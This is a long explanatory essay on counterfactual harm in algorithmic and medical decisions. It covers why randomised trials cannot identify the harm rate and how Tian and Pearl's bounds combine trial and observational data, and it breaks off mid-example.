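# Why data cannot fully identify counterfactual harm, and what a harm constraint can do about it

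## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

An action causes counterfactual harm to a person if that person would have been better off had the agent done something else. Much of ethics and law relies on this everyday idea. Doctors learn to do no harm, and a plaintiff who sues for negligence has to establish a significant harm. Philosophers have argued for decades over what harm means. Statisticians and computer scientists joined them more recently, because algorithms now inform decisions in medicine, finance and criminal justice, and a rule that forbids a machine to do harm needs a definition that a machine can apply. But we can observe only one side of the comparison. A patient either takes a drug or goes without, and nobody sees how the same patient would have fared otherwise.

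*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a formal definition of harm for use in algorithmic decisions and opens with an example. A disease kills half of the patients who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore end with 80% of patients alive. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because it kills nobody who would have lived without it. They cite no survey for this, but the preference seems reasonable.

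### The comparative account and the default action

Philosophers call the idea the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues against the account but thinks it is probably the most widely held. In its standard form, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. It benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off. Someone who breaks your leg while saving your life harms you in one respect but still benefits you overall. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, uses possible worlds to compare how the person fares as a result of the event with how she fares in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The account is simple, and it can explain why death is a harm, which many of its rivals cannot.

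The comparison does not specify what the agent would have done instead. Suppose Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been happier with them, so Alice seems to have harmed him, when intuitively she has only failed to do him a favour. Richens and colleagues answer this well-known objection by measuring harm against a default action. If the default is that Alice gives Bob nothing, her action matches it and the harm is zero, whatever Bob's tastes. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them.

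Harm in medical cases also depends on the default action. If a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies, the default is no treatment, so the passer-by did no harm. If a doctor does nothing when guidelines require treatment 1, and the patient dies, the default is treatment 1. Since that treatment would have cured 60% of the patients who die without it, the expected harm of the doctor's inaction, given that death, is 0.6. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) criticise this way of counting harm, but they also use the existing standard of care as the baseline when there are several treatments to choose from.

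The default is therefore an input to any judgment of harm, much as a drug trial needs a control arm to measure an effect. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it. They consider this a strength, because whether an action was harmful depends on what it is compared with. The drawback is that any action has zero harm compared with itself, so a hospital that made treatment 2 its default would find no harm in treatment 2. They correctly reply that this zero means only that the treatment is no worse than itself, but whoever sets a machine's default still decides much of the answer in advance.

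A fixed default helps with one of Carlson's objections. Suppose you can throw a dart at board 1, which pays $1,000, or at board 2, which pays $100. If you had not hit board 1, you would have hit the thin ring around it, worth $1,200. If you had not hit board 2, you would have missed everything. On the standard account, hitting board 1 harms you and hitting board 2 benefits you, yet you have no reason at all to prefer board 2. This happens because the baseline shifts with the action. Against any single baseline, $1,000 cannot count as a harm while $100 counts as a benefit. Carlson doubts repairs of this kind, and argues tentatively that a version of the account with explicit contrasts does not help much either. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, is more hopeful. He answers five standard objections, including the golf-club kind, partly by holding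 that the comparisons depend on context, as counterfactual statements generally do. A declared default makes that context explicit.

Pre-emption is a harder case for the comparative account. You punch Carlson and break his nose, but if you hadn't, he would have been hit with a baseball bat and injured more badly. On the comparative account, your punch benefits him. Richens and colleagues respond by letting the analyst count only effects along chosen causal paths. To find the direct harm of the punch, the analyst keeps the bat unused, as it actually was, and compares a broken nose with an intact one.

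They also concede that no single formula matches intuition in every case. In one example, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The two examples have the same causal structure, but the thief seems to harm Bob, while Alice arguably does not. The analyst must therefore choose between direct and total harm case by case, and a sceptic may suspect that analysts choose the measure that gives the verdict they already hold. Analyses of drug trials usually use total harm, which compares outcomes with nothing held fixed.

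### Potential outcomes and the four response types

Let Y be 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if the patient dies. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y0, the outcome under the default, and Y1, the outcome under the action being considered. A patient's record contains only one of them, Y1 if the patient was treated and Y0 if not. *What's the Harm?* (2022), a statistics paper on the share of people whom a treatment affects negatively, defines the individual treatment effect as Y1 − Y0. Since each potential outcome has two possible values, there are four kinds of patient. The last two columns of the table give their shares under the two treatments, with no treatment as the default.

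| Response type | Y0 | Y1 | Effect | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Recovers only if treated | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Recovers only if untreated (the harmed) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Recovers neither way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The notation assumes that a treated patient has a definite Y0. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. If he is right, no fact determines the entries in some of the table's columns. For now, we assume that those entries exist.

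The shares come from a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable as a fixed function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. Given values for the background factors, the equations determine the outcome under every action, including those the agent did not take. The probability of a counterfactual is then the total probability of the background states that make it true. Richens and colleagues' example has three background factors, which they assume are independent. Half of patients are robust, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Untreated patients recover if they are robust, patients on treatment 1 recover if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 recover if they are not allergic.

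The recovery rate under the default, s0, is therefore 0.5. The recovery rate under the action, s1, is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 for treatment 1 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for treatment 2. No robust patient can die on treatment 1, so it harms nobody. Treatment 2 harms patients who are both robust and allergic, and they make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients.

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients but harms only 10% in the comparative sense. The other 10% die of the allergy but would otherwise have died of the disease, which corresponds to the bat in the baseball bat example. We get the 10% figure by assuming that the allergy is independent of robustness. If the allergy affected only patients who were not robust, treatment 2 would have the same recovery rate but would harm nobody.

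### From a definition to a harm rate

Richens and colleagues define harm for an action a, a context x (such as the patient's medical history) and an outcome y that has already occurred. Let U be the person's utility, a number for how good the result is for them, and let 0 stand for the default action. Then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y0 = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(0, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have brought. Each term takes the utility the person lost by the agent's not choosing the default and weights it by the probability, given everything that did happen, that the default would have led to y′. If the default would have been worse, the maximum is zero, so possible gains never cancel possible losses. Benefit, b, is the same sum with the two utilities swapped inside the maximum. For the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it, average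 h over the outcomes that the action may produce.

With two outcomes this collapses to something simple. Let the person care only about survival, so that U = Y. The maximum equals 1 when the patient died and would have recovered under the default, and it is 0 in the other three cases. The average of h is then a probability:

H = P(Y0 = 1, Y1 = 0)

This is the harm rate, the share of patients in the third row of the table. The step requires that nothing influences both which treatment a patient gets and how that patient would respond, which random assignment ensures. H is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

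Definitions of counterfactual harm differ when there are more than two outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud use a version that counts only how many individuals are harmed, meaning those for whom Y1 is worse than Y0 by any amount. This version gives the same weight to being cured with nausea rather than without it as to dying rather than being cured, which they raise as an objection to counterfactual harm. The definition by Richens and colleagues uses U to account for how much worse the outcome is, so some objections to one version don't apply to the other. The versions agree when there are two outcomes and U = Y, which is the case for the two treatments.

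### Before the act, after the act, and for one patient

H is the number for someone deciding whether to act: of the people who will get this treatment, what share will it harm? Once a patient has died, a relative or a court will want a different number, the chance that this death was due to the treatment. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, treat this as the probability of necessity, which has long interested epidemiologists and lawyers. For a death after treatment it is

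PN = P(Y0 = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

where A = 1 means that the patient had the treatment. In words, it is the probability that a treated patient who died would have recovered under the default. With U = Y this is exactly the value of h for a death, so the definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, applied after the fact, yields PN, and its average beforehand yields H. In a randomised trial the two differ only by the death rate among the treated:

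H = (1 − s1) × PN

For treatment 2, PN is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so half of the patients who died on it would have lived without it. For treatment 1, PN is 0.

Tian and Pearl define two related probabilities. The probability of sufficiency, PS, applies to people who did not have the treatment and did well. In the example it is P(Y1 = 0 | A = 0, Y = 1), the chance that an untreated survivor would have died if treated. It matters to a policy maker who is considering exposing a healthy population to something. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, is the probability that the outcome would occur with the treatment and not without it. When the outcome is bad, as death is here, PNS is the same as H.

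The three are linked, because every harmed person either had the treatment and died or went without it and recovered:

H = P(A = 1, Y = 0) × PN + P(A = 0, Y = 1) × PS

In a trial that gives treatment 2 to half of its patients and nothing to the rest, a tenth of all patients are treated and die. With PN = 0.5, this group contributes 0.05. Another quarter are untreated and recover. One robust patient in five is allergic, so PS is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and this group also contributes 0.05. The sum is 0.1, which matches the share of all patients who are both robust and allergic.

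We cannot tell from these numbers whether the treatment harmed a given patient, because that depends on the patient's own Y0, which nobody observes for a treated patient.

| Question | Asked | Quantity | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of patients will the treatment harm? | Before | H | 0 | 0.1 |
| How likely is it that this death was due to the treatment? | After a death | PN | 0 | 0.5 |
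| Did the treatment harm this patient? | After a death | Y0 of that patient | No | Yes in half of the deaths, with no telling which |

PN determines whether an individual patient was harmed only when it is zero or one. It is zero for treatment 1, so treatment 1 harmed none of the patients who died. Neither treatment harmed a patient who recovered, because recovery is the better of the two possible outcomes.

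### Benefit minus harm

Harm and benefit each depend on a pairing that no one observes, but their difference does not. For any two numbers u and v,

max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} = u − v

because one of the two maxima is zero and the other holds the whole gap. Let u be a patient's utility under the action and v the same patient's utility under the default. The first maximum is then the benefit to that patient and the second is the harm. Now average over patients. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, whatever the pairing, and so

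E(b | a) − E(h | a) = E(U | a) − E(U | 0)

Richens and colleagues prove this as their first theorem. With two outcomes, it follows from the table of response types. The recovery rate s1 is the sum of the first two rows, and s0 is the sum of the first and third. Subtracting s0 from s1 cancels the first row, so s1 − s0 = B − H, where B is the share who recover only if treated. This difference is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2.

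Each average on the right of the identity involves one potential outcome, so each arm of a randomised trial supplies one of them, but neither arm supplies a term on the left. A trial of any size therefore determines the difference between benefit and harm but not the level of either. Learning H some other way would also give B, since B = H + 0.3 for both treatments. Otherwise, a doctor looking at recovery rates of 50% and 80% knows that the treatment saves at least 30% of patients, but not whether it saves more while killing others.

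An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between treatments 1 and 2, because raising benefit and harm by the same amount leaves expected utility unchanged. What Sawant and Stensrud call interventionist harm occurs only when expected utility is lower under the new treatment than under the standard one. Neither treatment is harmful in that sense, since both raise the survival rate by 30 percentage points. Under their counterfactual definition, a treatment is harmful whenever H is above zero, so treatment 2 is harmful and treatment 1 is not. Favouring treatment 1 on grounds of harm therefore requires knowing how the two potential outcomes pair up within patients, which cannot be determined from the recovery rates.

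## Why a perfect randomised trial does not fix the harm rate

Suppose a hospital tests an unlabelled drug in a randomised trial with a huge sample, where every patient follows the assignment and nobody drops out. Half of the untreated patients recover, and so do 80% of the treated ones. The drug could be treatment 1, which harms nobody, or treatment 2, which harms a tenth of patients, and the hospital can't tell which from these results. Recruiting more patients won't help, because a trial of any size gives only the two recovery rates, and the hospital needs a third number to work out the harm rate.

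### Three unknowns and two equations

Alongside H and B (the share who recover only if treated), let R be the share of patients who recover either way and N the share who recover neither way. The four shares add up to 1, so any three of them determine the fourth. Each recovery rate is the sum of two of them:

s0 = R + H

s1 = R + B

That makes two equations for three unknowns. We can write the other shares in terms of H:

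R = s0 − H, B = s1 − s0 + H, N = 1 − s1 − H

For the hospital's drug, R is 0.5 − H, B is 0.3 + H and N is 0.2 − H. Setting H to 0 gives the shares for treatment 1, and setting it to 0.1 gives the shares for treatment 2. Setting it to 0.07 fits the trial just as well, with R = 0.43, B = 0.37 and N = 0.13. Since no share can be negative, H must be between 0 and 0.2, and every value in that range fits the trial equally well.

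Suppose one patient would recover with or without treatment, and another would die either way. If we swap their outcomes under treatment and leave their untreated outcomes alone, the first patient now dies if treated, and the second recovers only if treated. The recovery rates with and without treatment stay the same, but there is one more harmed patient and one more saved patient. If we do this to a tenth of the population from each group, treatment 1 turns into treatment 2.

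*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) similarly describes counterfactuals as rules for matching members of the treated group with members of the control group. We can observe both groups in a trial but not the matching between them. The paper concludes that the choice of a rule rests on conviction, since even a randomised experiment generally can't falsify the rule.

### Two causal models with the same trial results

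We can also prove this with the structural causal models behind the two treatments. A coin flip decides who gets the drug. Models 1 and 2 use the earlier equations for treatments 1 and 2 respectively, with the same shares of robust, resistant and allergic patients as before.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treated and recovered | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Treated and died | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.25 | 0.25 |
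| Untreated and died | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harm rate H | 0 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a death after treatment was due to it (PN) | 0 | 0.5 |

The first four rows contain everything a trial can show, and they are identical. They would still be identical if the coin were biased, because each arm's recovery rate would stay the same.

A larger trial would not help the hospital tell model 1 from model 2. Each patient's record has the same probability under both models, so the whole set of records does too, whether there are a hundred patients or ten million. If the hospital thinks the two models are equally likely before the trial, it should still think so afterwards.

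Richens and colleagues prove a general version. They first show that for any set of recovery rates there is a model in which the two potential outcomes are independent. They then shift some probability between states where the outcomes agree and states where they differ, which changes the harm without changing any recovery rate. In the running example, independence gives H = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, as in treatment 2, and shifting as much probability as possible towards agreement gives treatment 1.

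The construction works only when the outcomes with and without treatment are both uncertain. If a disease kills every untreated patient, H is zero for any drug, because nobody would have survived without it. If every treated patient recovers, H is also zero. In these rare cases, recovery rates do determine H.

Models that fit the same trial can differ by much more than the two treatments do. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which half of the patients recover in each arm, so the drug seems to do nothing. In one model that fits this result, the drug really does nothing, and a patient who took it and died would have died anyway. In another, half of the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated, so every patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. H is 0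 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, and PN is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

### Sampling error, confounding and variation between groups

Three more familiar problems can look like this one, but each has a remedy that leaves H undetermined.

A larger trial estimates recovery rates more precisely. With 100 treated patients, the standard error of an 80% recovery rate is 4 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.4. But even exact recovery rates would not determine the harm rate H, because models with H = 0 and H = 0.1 fit them equally well.

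Confounding arises when something influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive and 32% of untreated patients do. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. A randomised trial would correct the mistake by measuring these last two rates. Their difference implies that the harm rate exceeds the benefit rate by 15 percentage points, but it doesn't determine either rate. In the example's model, the drug harms 22.5% of patients and saves 7.5%, but in another model with the same trial results, it would harm 15% and save none.

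Tian and Pearl check whether a stricter assumption of no confounding would narrow the limits on H. The usual assumption is that each potential outcome, taken alone, is unrelated to the treatment the patient actually received. The stricter one is that the two outcomes, taken together, are unrelated to it. Tian and Pearl find that the limits are the same under both assumptions, so better randomisation would not narrow them.

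A trial with enough patients in each group can also reveal that a drug works better for some groups than for others. But each group has its own four response types and its own unknown harm rate. Suppose treatment 2 raises recovery from 50% to 80% among both men and women, and harms a tenth of each. Recovery rates are the same for both sexes, yet a tenth of patients die because of the drug. Splitting patients into groups can narrow the range for H, but the trial still cannot identify the harm rate within any group where the outcomes under both treatments remain uncertain.

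### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that cases like these two treatments are the norm. They sort causal questions into three layers, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first layer is about seeing, such as how often patients who took a drug recovered. The second is about doing, such as how many would recover if everyone took it. The third is about imagining, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. H belongs to the third layer because it refers to one person's outcomes under two incompatible actions.

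They say that a causal model's third layer collapses into its second if every model that matches it on all interventions also matches it on all counterfactuals. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the layers almost never collapse. This means that if we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability that any of its layers collapses would be zero. So even the complete results of every possible experiment would almost never settle every counterfactual question.

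The proof that counterfactuals don't reduce to experiments uses the same kind of exchange as between the two patients above. It swaps the values of some potential outcome between two background states where they differ, with a small probability. In one worked example, a swap with probability 0.005 leaves all the observational and experimental results the same but raises by 0.005 the probability that a patient would survive both with and without high blood pressure.

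The theorem guarantees only that some counterfactual question remains open, not which one. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give a complete procedure for deciding which counterfactual probabilities we can work out from experiments. We can work out some of them, but we can't work out the joint probability of a person's outcomes with and without treatment unless we add an assumption such as monotonicity, which means that the treatment never makes anyone worse off.

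*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) labels the same joint probability an assumption. The paper is about choosing which studies to run when data can only bound a causal effect. For a problem about physical activity and diabetes, it lists six candidates, each with a cost. Five are trials that somebody could run. The sixth is the joint probability, and its cost is for committing to the assumption.

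The theorem does not rule out computing counterfactuals from a known mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues mention molecular biology and Newtonian physics as fields where scientists may be able to work out the equations and then compute any counterfactual from them. If doctors knew exactly what makes patients robust and what makes them allergic, they could calculate H, but the trial's recovery rates could not replace that biological knowledge.

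### Treating the same person twice

The most natural reply is to try both options on the same person. This is impossible when the outcome is death, since, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, nobody can resuscitate the patients and give them the other treatment, but many conditions come back. Suppose a drug relieves 80% of headaches, and half of headaches go away without it. A patient takes the drug for Monday's headache and nothing for Tuesday's.

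We then know this patient's outcome with the drug on Monday and without it on Tuesday. Harm depends on both outcomes for the same headache, so we have to assume that Monday's outcome without the drug would have been the same as Tuesday's. Suppose the drug works like treatment 1, so it never makes a headache worse. If robustness and resistance are lasting traits, perhaps genetic ones, no patient will get relief only on the untreated day, and the study will correctly find a harm rate of zero.

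Now suppose that robustness and resistance vary at random from one headache to the next. The outcomes on the two days are then independent, so 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of patients will get relief only on the untreated day. The study will give a harm rate of 10% for a drug that harms nobody. For a drug that works like treatment 2, it would give 10% whether these traits are fixed or vary. A result of 10% could therefore mean that the drug is harmful, or that it is harmless and its users vary from day to day.

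Investigators can check part of the assumption by leaving the same patient untreated for several headaches. If relief varies from one headache to the next, the background factors aren't constant. If it never varies, that is good evidence that they are. Reversing the order of the two options can also reveal whether the drug's effects carry over to the next day. This evidence may be enough in practice for a stable condition and a short-lived drug, but it still only supports an assumption about how Monday's headache would have gone without treatment, which nobody observed.

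*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) defines a counterfactual distribution as realizable if some set of physical operations can produce samples from it, including the dependence between different counterfactuals for the same unit. No set of physical operations lets an experimenter run one mechanism twice on the same unit with conflicting inputs. A patient treated on Monday and again on Tuesday counts as two units unless we assume that nothing relevant has changed.

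### Hospital records and finer outcomes

Ordinary hospital records, in which doctors and patients choose the treatment, can rule out some harm. A treated patient who recovered was not harmed, and an untreated patient who died would not have been harmed by treatment, because death is already the worse outcome. That leaves treated patients who died and untreated patients who recovered, so H can't exceed their combined share. Tian and Pearl show that this is all we can learn about H from records alone. If a hospital's records had the same four shares as the table above, but without random assignment, H could be anything from 0 to 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, and PN anything from 0 to 1.

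Combining records with a trial sometimes narrows the range of possible harm rates, but still leaves too many unknowns to determine the rate. Tian and Pearl count eight groups of people, since each of the four response types divides into those who would take the treatment by choice and those who would not. The eight shares add up to 1, so seven are free. Records supply three independent numbers and a trial supplies two more, which leaves two unknowns. One is how outcomes with and without treatment are paired among people who chose the treatment, and the other is how they are paired among people who did not.

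Measuring the outcome more finely leaves more shares undetermined. Suppose we distinguish death, survival with a disability and full recovery. Each patient now has one of nine response types, because any of three outcomes without treatment can go with any of three outcomes with it. The nine shares sum to one, so eight are free. The trial gives two independent numbers from each arm, which leaves four shares undetermined. With k possible outcomes, the number undetermined is (k² − 1) − 2(k − 1) = (k − 1)².

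| Possible outcomes | Response types | Free shares | Numbers from the trial | Still undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 99 | 18 | 81 |

Counting types is enough even though patients differ in countless ways that vary continuously. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) shows that when the observed variables have finitely many values, a model with finitely many background states can reproduce every counterfactual distribution that a more complicated model with the same causal diagram allows. The number of states needed comes from counting functions from causes to effects, and a response type is such a function, from treatments to outcomes.

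Adding a third arm to the trial doesn't help either. If the hospital compared no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2 in one trial, there would be eight response types with seven free shares, but only three recovery rates to determine them. The new arm would not show how patients' outcomes under treatment 2 pair up with their outcomes without treatment.

### Harm defined through actual causation

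Perhaps the trouble lies in the definition of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a more refined one, based on what actually caused the outcome. Roughly, an action harms someone if it led to an outcome that is worse than an alternative would have produced and also worse than a default level of utility. To decide whether the action was the cause, the analyst may hold some other variables at their actual values. If none are held fixed, the test is the ordinary one of whether the outcome would have happened anyway.

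Harm is defined relative to a setting, which is a causal model together with particular values of its background factors. Suppose an allergic patient takes treatment 2 and dies, when the only alternative was no treatment and the default utility is that of survival. If the patient was robust, they would have lived without the drug, so it harmed them. If they were not robust, they would have died anyway. In a model that contains only the treatment and the outcome, there is nothing else to hold fixed, so in that case the drug didn't harm them. The hospital's record is the same whether or not the patient was robust.

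To turn these verdicts into a harm rate, we have to add up the probabilities of the settings in which the drug does harm. Beckers and colleagues assign probabilities to settings in the quantitative version of their account. Here we need the probability that a patient is both robust and allergic, which depends on whether the two traits are independent. We can't determine that from the trial results, so the harm rate under their definition depends on the same unknown as H.

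A more detailed model can change which patients count as harmed. If the model separates deaths caused by the allergy from deaths caused by the disease, we can hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill the second patient. The drug then did harm them, even though they would have died without it. Every allergic patient now counts as harmed, so the harm rate is 20%. Autopsies could confirm this rate if they reliably distinguished the two causes of death. But the hospital would need to know how the drug and the disease kill, and it can't learn that from recovery rates alone.

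## What the data do fix: bounds on the harm rate and the probability of necessity

From the hospital's trial, we can tell that the harm rate of its unlabelled drug is between 0 and 0.2, but not its exact value. We can calculate such limits, called bounds, for both the harm rate (H) and the probability of necessity (PN) without assuming anything about how the drug works.

### Bounds from a trial alone

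None of the four response types can have a negative share. Since R = s0 − H, H can't be more than s0. Since N = 1 − s1 − H, it can't be more than 1 − s1. And since B = s1 − s0 + H, it can't be less than s0 − s1. Therefore

max(0, s0 − s1) ≤ H ≤ min(s0, 1 − s1)

The upper limits hold because a drug can harm only patients who would recover without it and die with it. The lower limit is above zero when the drug reduces the recovery rate. If recovery falls from 50% to 30%, the drug must harm at least 20% of patients, because nothing else could cause the fall.

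For the hospital's drug, s0 − s1 is negative, so the lower end is 0. The upper end is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.2. To reach the lower end, we pair the outcomes so that everyone who would recover untreated also recovers on the drug:

| H = 0 | Recovers untreated | Dies untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers if treated | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Dies if treated | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

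To reach the upper end, we pair them so that everyone who dies on the drug would have lived without it:

| H = 0.2 | Recovers untreated | Dies untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers if treated | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Dies if treated | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The trial determines the totals, so the four inner cells can change only together. Treatment 1 is the upper table, and treatment 2 lies halfway between the two. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, write the inner cells in terms of a single "slack" number that cannot be determined from any trial. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, trace limits of this kind to work published by the mathematicians Bonferroni, Fréchet and Hoeffding between 1936 and 1940.

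The width of the interval equals the smallest of s0, s1, 1 − s0 and 1 − s1, the share of the rarest result in either arm. If 99% of treated patients recover, the interval is at most one percentage point wide. It is widest when 50% of patients recover in both arms, and H can then be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

Dividing by the death rate among the treated gives the bounds on PN in a randomised trial:

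max(0, (s0 − s1) / (1 − s1)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, s0 / (1 − s1))

For the hospital's drug, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1, since 0.5 / 0.2 is more than 1. So the hospital knows that the drug harms at most a fifth of patients, but the family of a patient who died on it learns nothing from the trial about whether the drug caused the death.

These bounds are sharp, which means that no narrower interval is valid without other kinds of data or further assumptions. Every value between the two ends is possible, because part of the population could follow the first table and the rest the second, in any proportion. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval does not shrink as the trial grows. A real trial also has sampling error, so with only 100 treated patients, the hospital could not confidently rule out a harm rate of 25%.

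### Adding records of what patients chose

Suppose the hospital then offers the drug to everyone and records who takes it and who recovers. Let s be the overall recovery rate in these records. Let q be the share of people in them who either took the drug and died or went without it and recovered. As we saw, q is the most that H can be if we have only the records. Tian and Pearl's bounds for the two sources together are

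max(0, s0 − s1, s0 − s, s − s1) ≤ H ≤ min(s0, 1 − s1, q, 1 − q − (s1 − s0))

| Limit on H | Reason |
|---|---|
| At least s0 − s1 | The drug lowers the recovery rate by this much |
| At least s0 − s | Patients who chose for themselves did worse than if nobody had taken the drug, so it harmed some who took it |
| At least s − s1 | Patients who chose for themselves did better than if everyone had taken the drug, so it would have harmed some who avoided it |
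| At most s0 | Anyone the drug harms would recover without it |
| At most 1 − s1 | Anyone the drug harms dies on it |
| At most q | Anyone the drug harms appears in the records as a treated death or an untreated recovery |
| At most 1 − q − (s1 − s0) | Anyone the drug saves appears in the records as a treated recovery or an untreated death, so B ≤ 1 − q, and H = B − (s1 − s0) |

Tian and Pearl found these limits by linear programming, which gives the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear conditions. The unknowns are the shares of the eight groups described earlier, and the trial and the records each fix certain sums of these shares. A computer program finds the smallest and largest H that satisfy all these conditions at once, so the bounds are sharp.

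Dawid and Senn reach the same result by a route that is easier to follow, although they oppose basing treatment decisions on such quantities. Every patient in the trial would have made some choice if left alone, but random assignment overrode it. We can call those who would take the drug choosers and the rest avoiders. The records show how choosers do on the drug and how avoiders do without it. We can then use the trial data to find the missing rates by subtraction. For example, subtracting the avoiders' recoveries from all the recoveries expected with no treatment leaves the choosers who would recover untreated.

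We can then apply the trial-only bounds to each group. As shares of the whole population, the lower bounds are max(0, s0 − s) for choosers and max(0, s − s1) for avoiders. These add up to the largest of Tian and Pearl's four lower terms, and the upper bounds add up to the smallest of their four upper terms.

Records don't narrow the bounds if patients choose at random. If half of the hospital's patients took the drug regardless of their health, s would be 0.65 and q would be 0.35, so H could still be anything from 0 to 0.2. Now suppose the drug is treatment 2, allergic patients know about their allergy and avoid the drug, and everyone else takes it. The 80% who take it all recover, and so do half of the 20% who avoid it, so s is 0.9 and q is 0.1. H is at least s − s1 and at most q. Both are 0.1, so H is exactly 0.1, and the hospital can rule out treatment 1.

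Mueller and Pearl (2022) explain in *Personalized Decision Making* that people's choices can reflect hidden factors that also affect how they respond. This confounding provides the extra information here, although it usually undermines a study.

### The drug lawsuit

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how much trial data and observational data can achieve together. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and the plaintiff is suing the manufacturer on his behalf. The manufacturer cites a trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate. The plaintiff replies that Mr. A, unlike the people in the trial, chose to take the drug, and produces records of people who chose for themselves whether to take it.

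| Deaths per 1,000 people | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| Records | 2 | 28 |

Neither the trial nor the records support Mr. A's case on their own. The trial doesn't bound PN for people who chose the drug, because it doesn't identify them. If we treated Mr. A as an ordinary trial participant, PN would be at least (16 − 14) / 16 = 0.125. In the records, people who took the drug died far less often than people who didn't, so the drug looks protective.

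The records cover equal numbers of users and non-users, so we can consider 1,000 of each. The trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these expected deaths, so none of the 1,000 users would have died without the drug. The two users who died must therefore have died because of the drug, so PN is 1.

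The general bounds for someone who chose the drug and died are

max(0, (s0 − s) / d) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (s0 − r) / d)

where d is the share of people in the records who took the drug and died, and r is the share who went without it and recovered. Here s0 is 0.986, s is 0.985 and d is 0.001, so the lower end is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1. The recovery rate in the treated arm, s1, does not appear in either bound, because the records already show how choosers fare on the drug.

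The figures imply that terminally ill patients avoid the drug. The manufacturer had suggested the opposite, that the records were biased because these patients might be keener to take it. Tian and Pearl also consider Mr. B, who went without the drug, survived and is now thinking of taking it. His risk of dying on it is PS, the probability of sufficiency, which lies between 0.2% and 3.1%. So it could be nearly twice the 1.6% death rate in the trial's treated arm and more than 15 times the 0.2% death rate among users in the records.

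Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and a small change in them would overturn the conclusion about Mr. A. If the trial's untreated death rate were 15 per 1,000 instead of 14, the lower bound on PN would fall from 1 to 0. If it were 13, the trial and the records would be inconsistent, because people who went untreated and died make up 14 per 1,000 of the population in the records. With 1,000 people in the untreated arm, the standard error of its death rate would be almost 4 per 1,000, so chance alone could easily produce either result.

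### The same trial results for men and women

Mueller and Pearl apply the bounds to a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, the drug works equally well for men and women. A later survey records who takes it when people can choose.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survive with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Trial: survive without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: take the drug | 70% | 70% |
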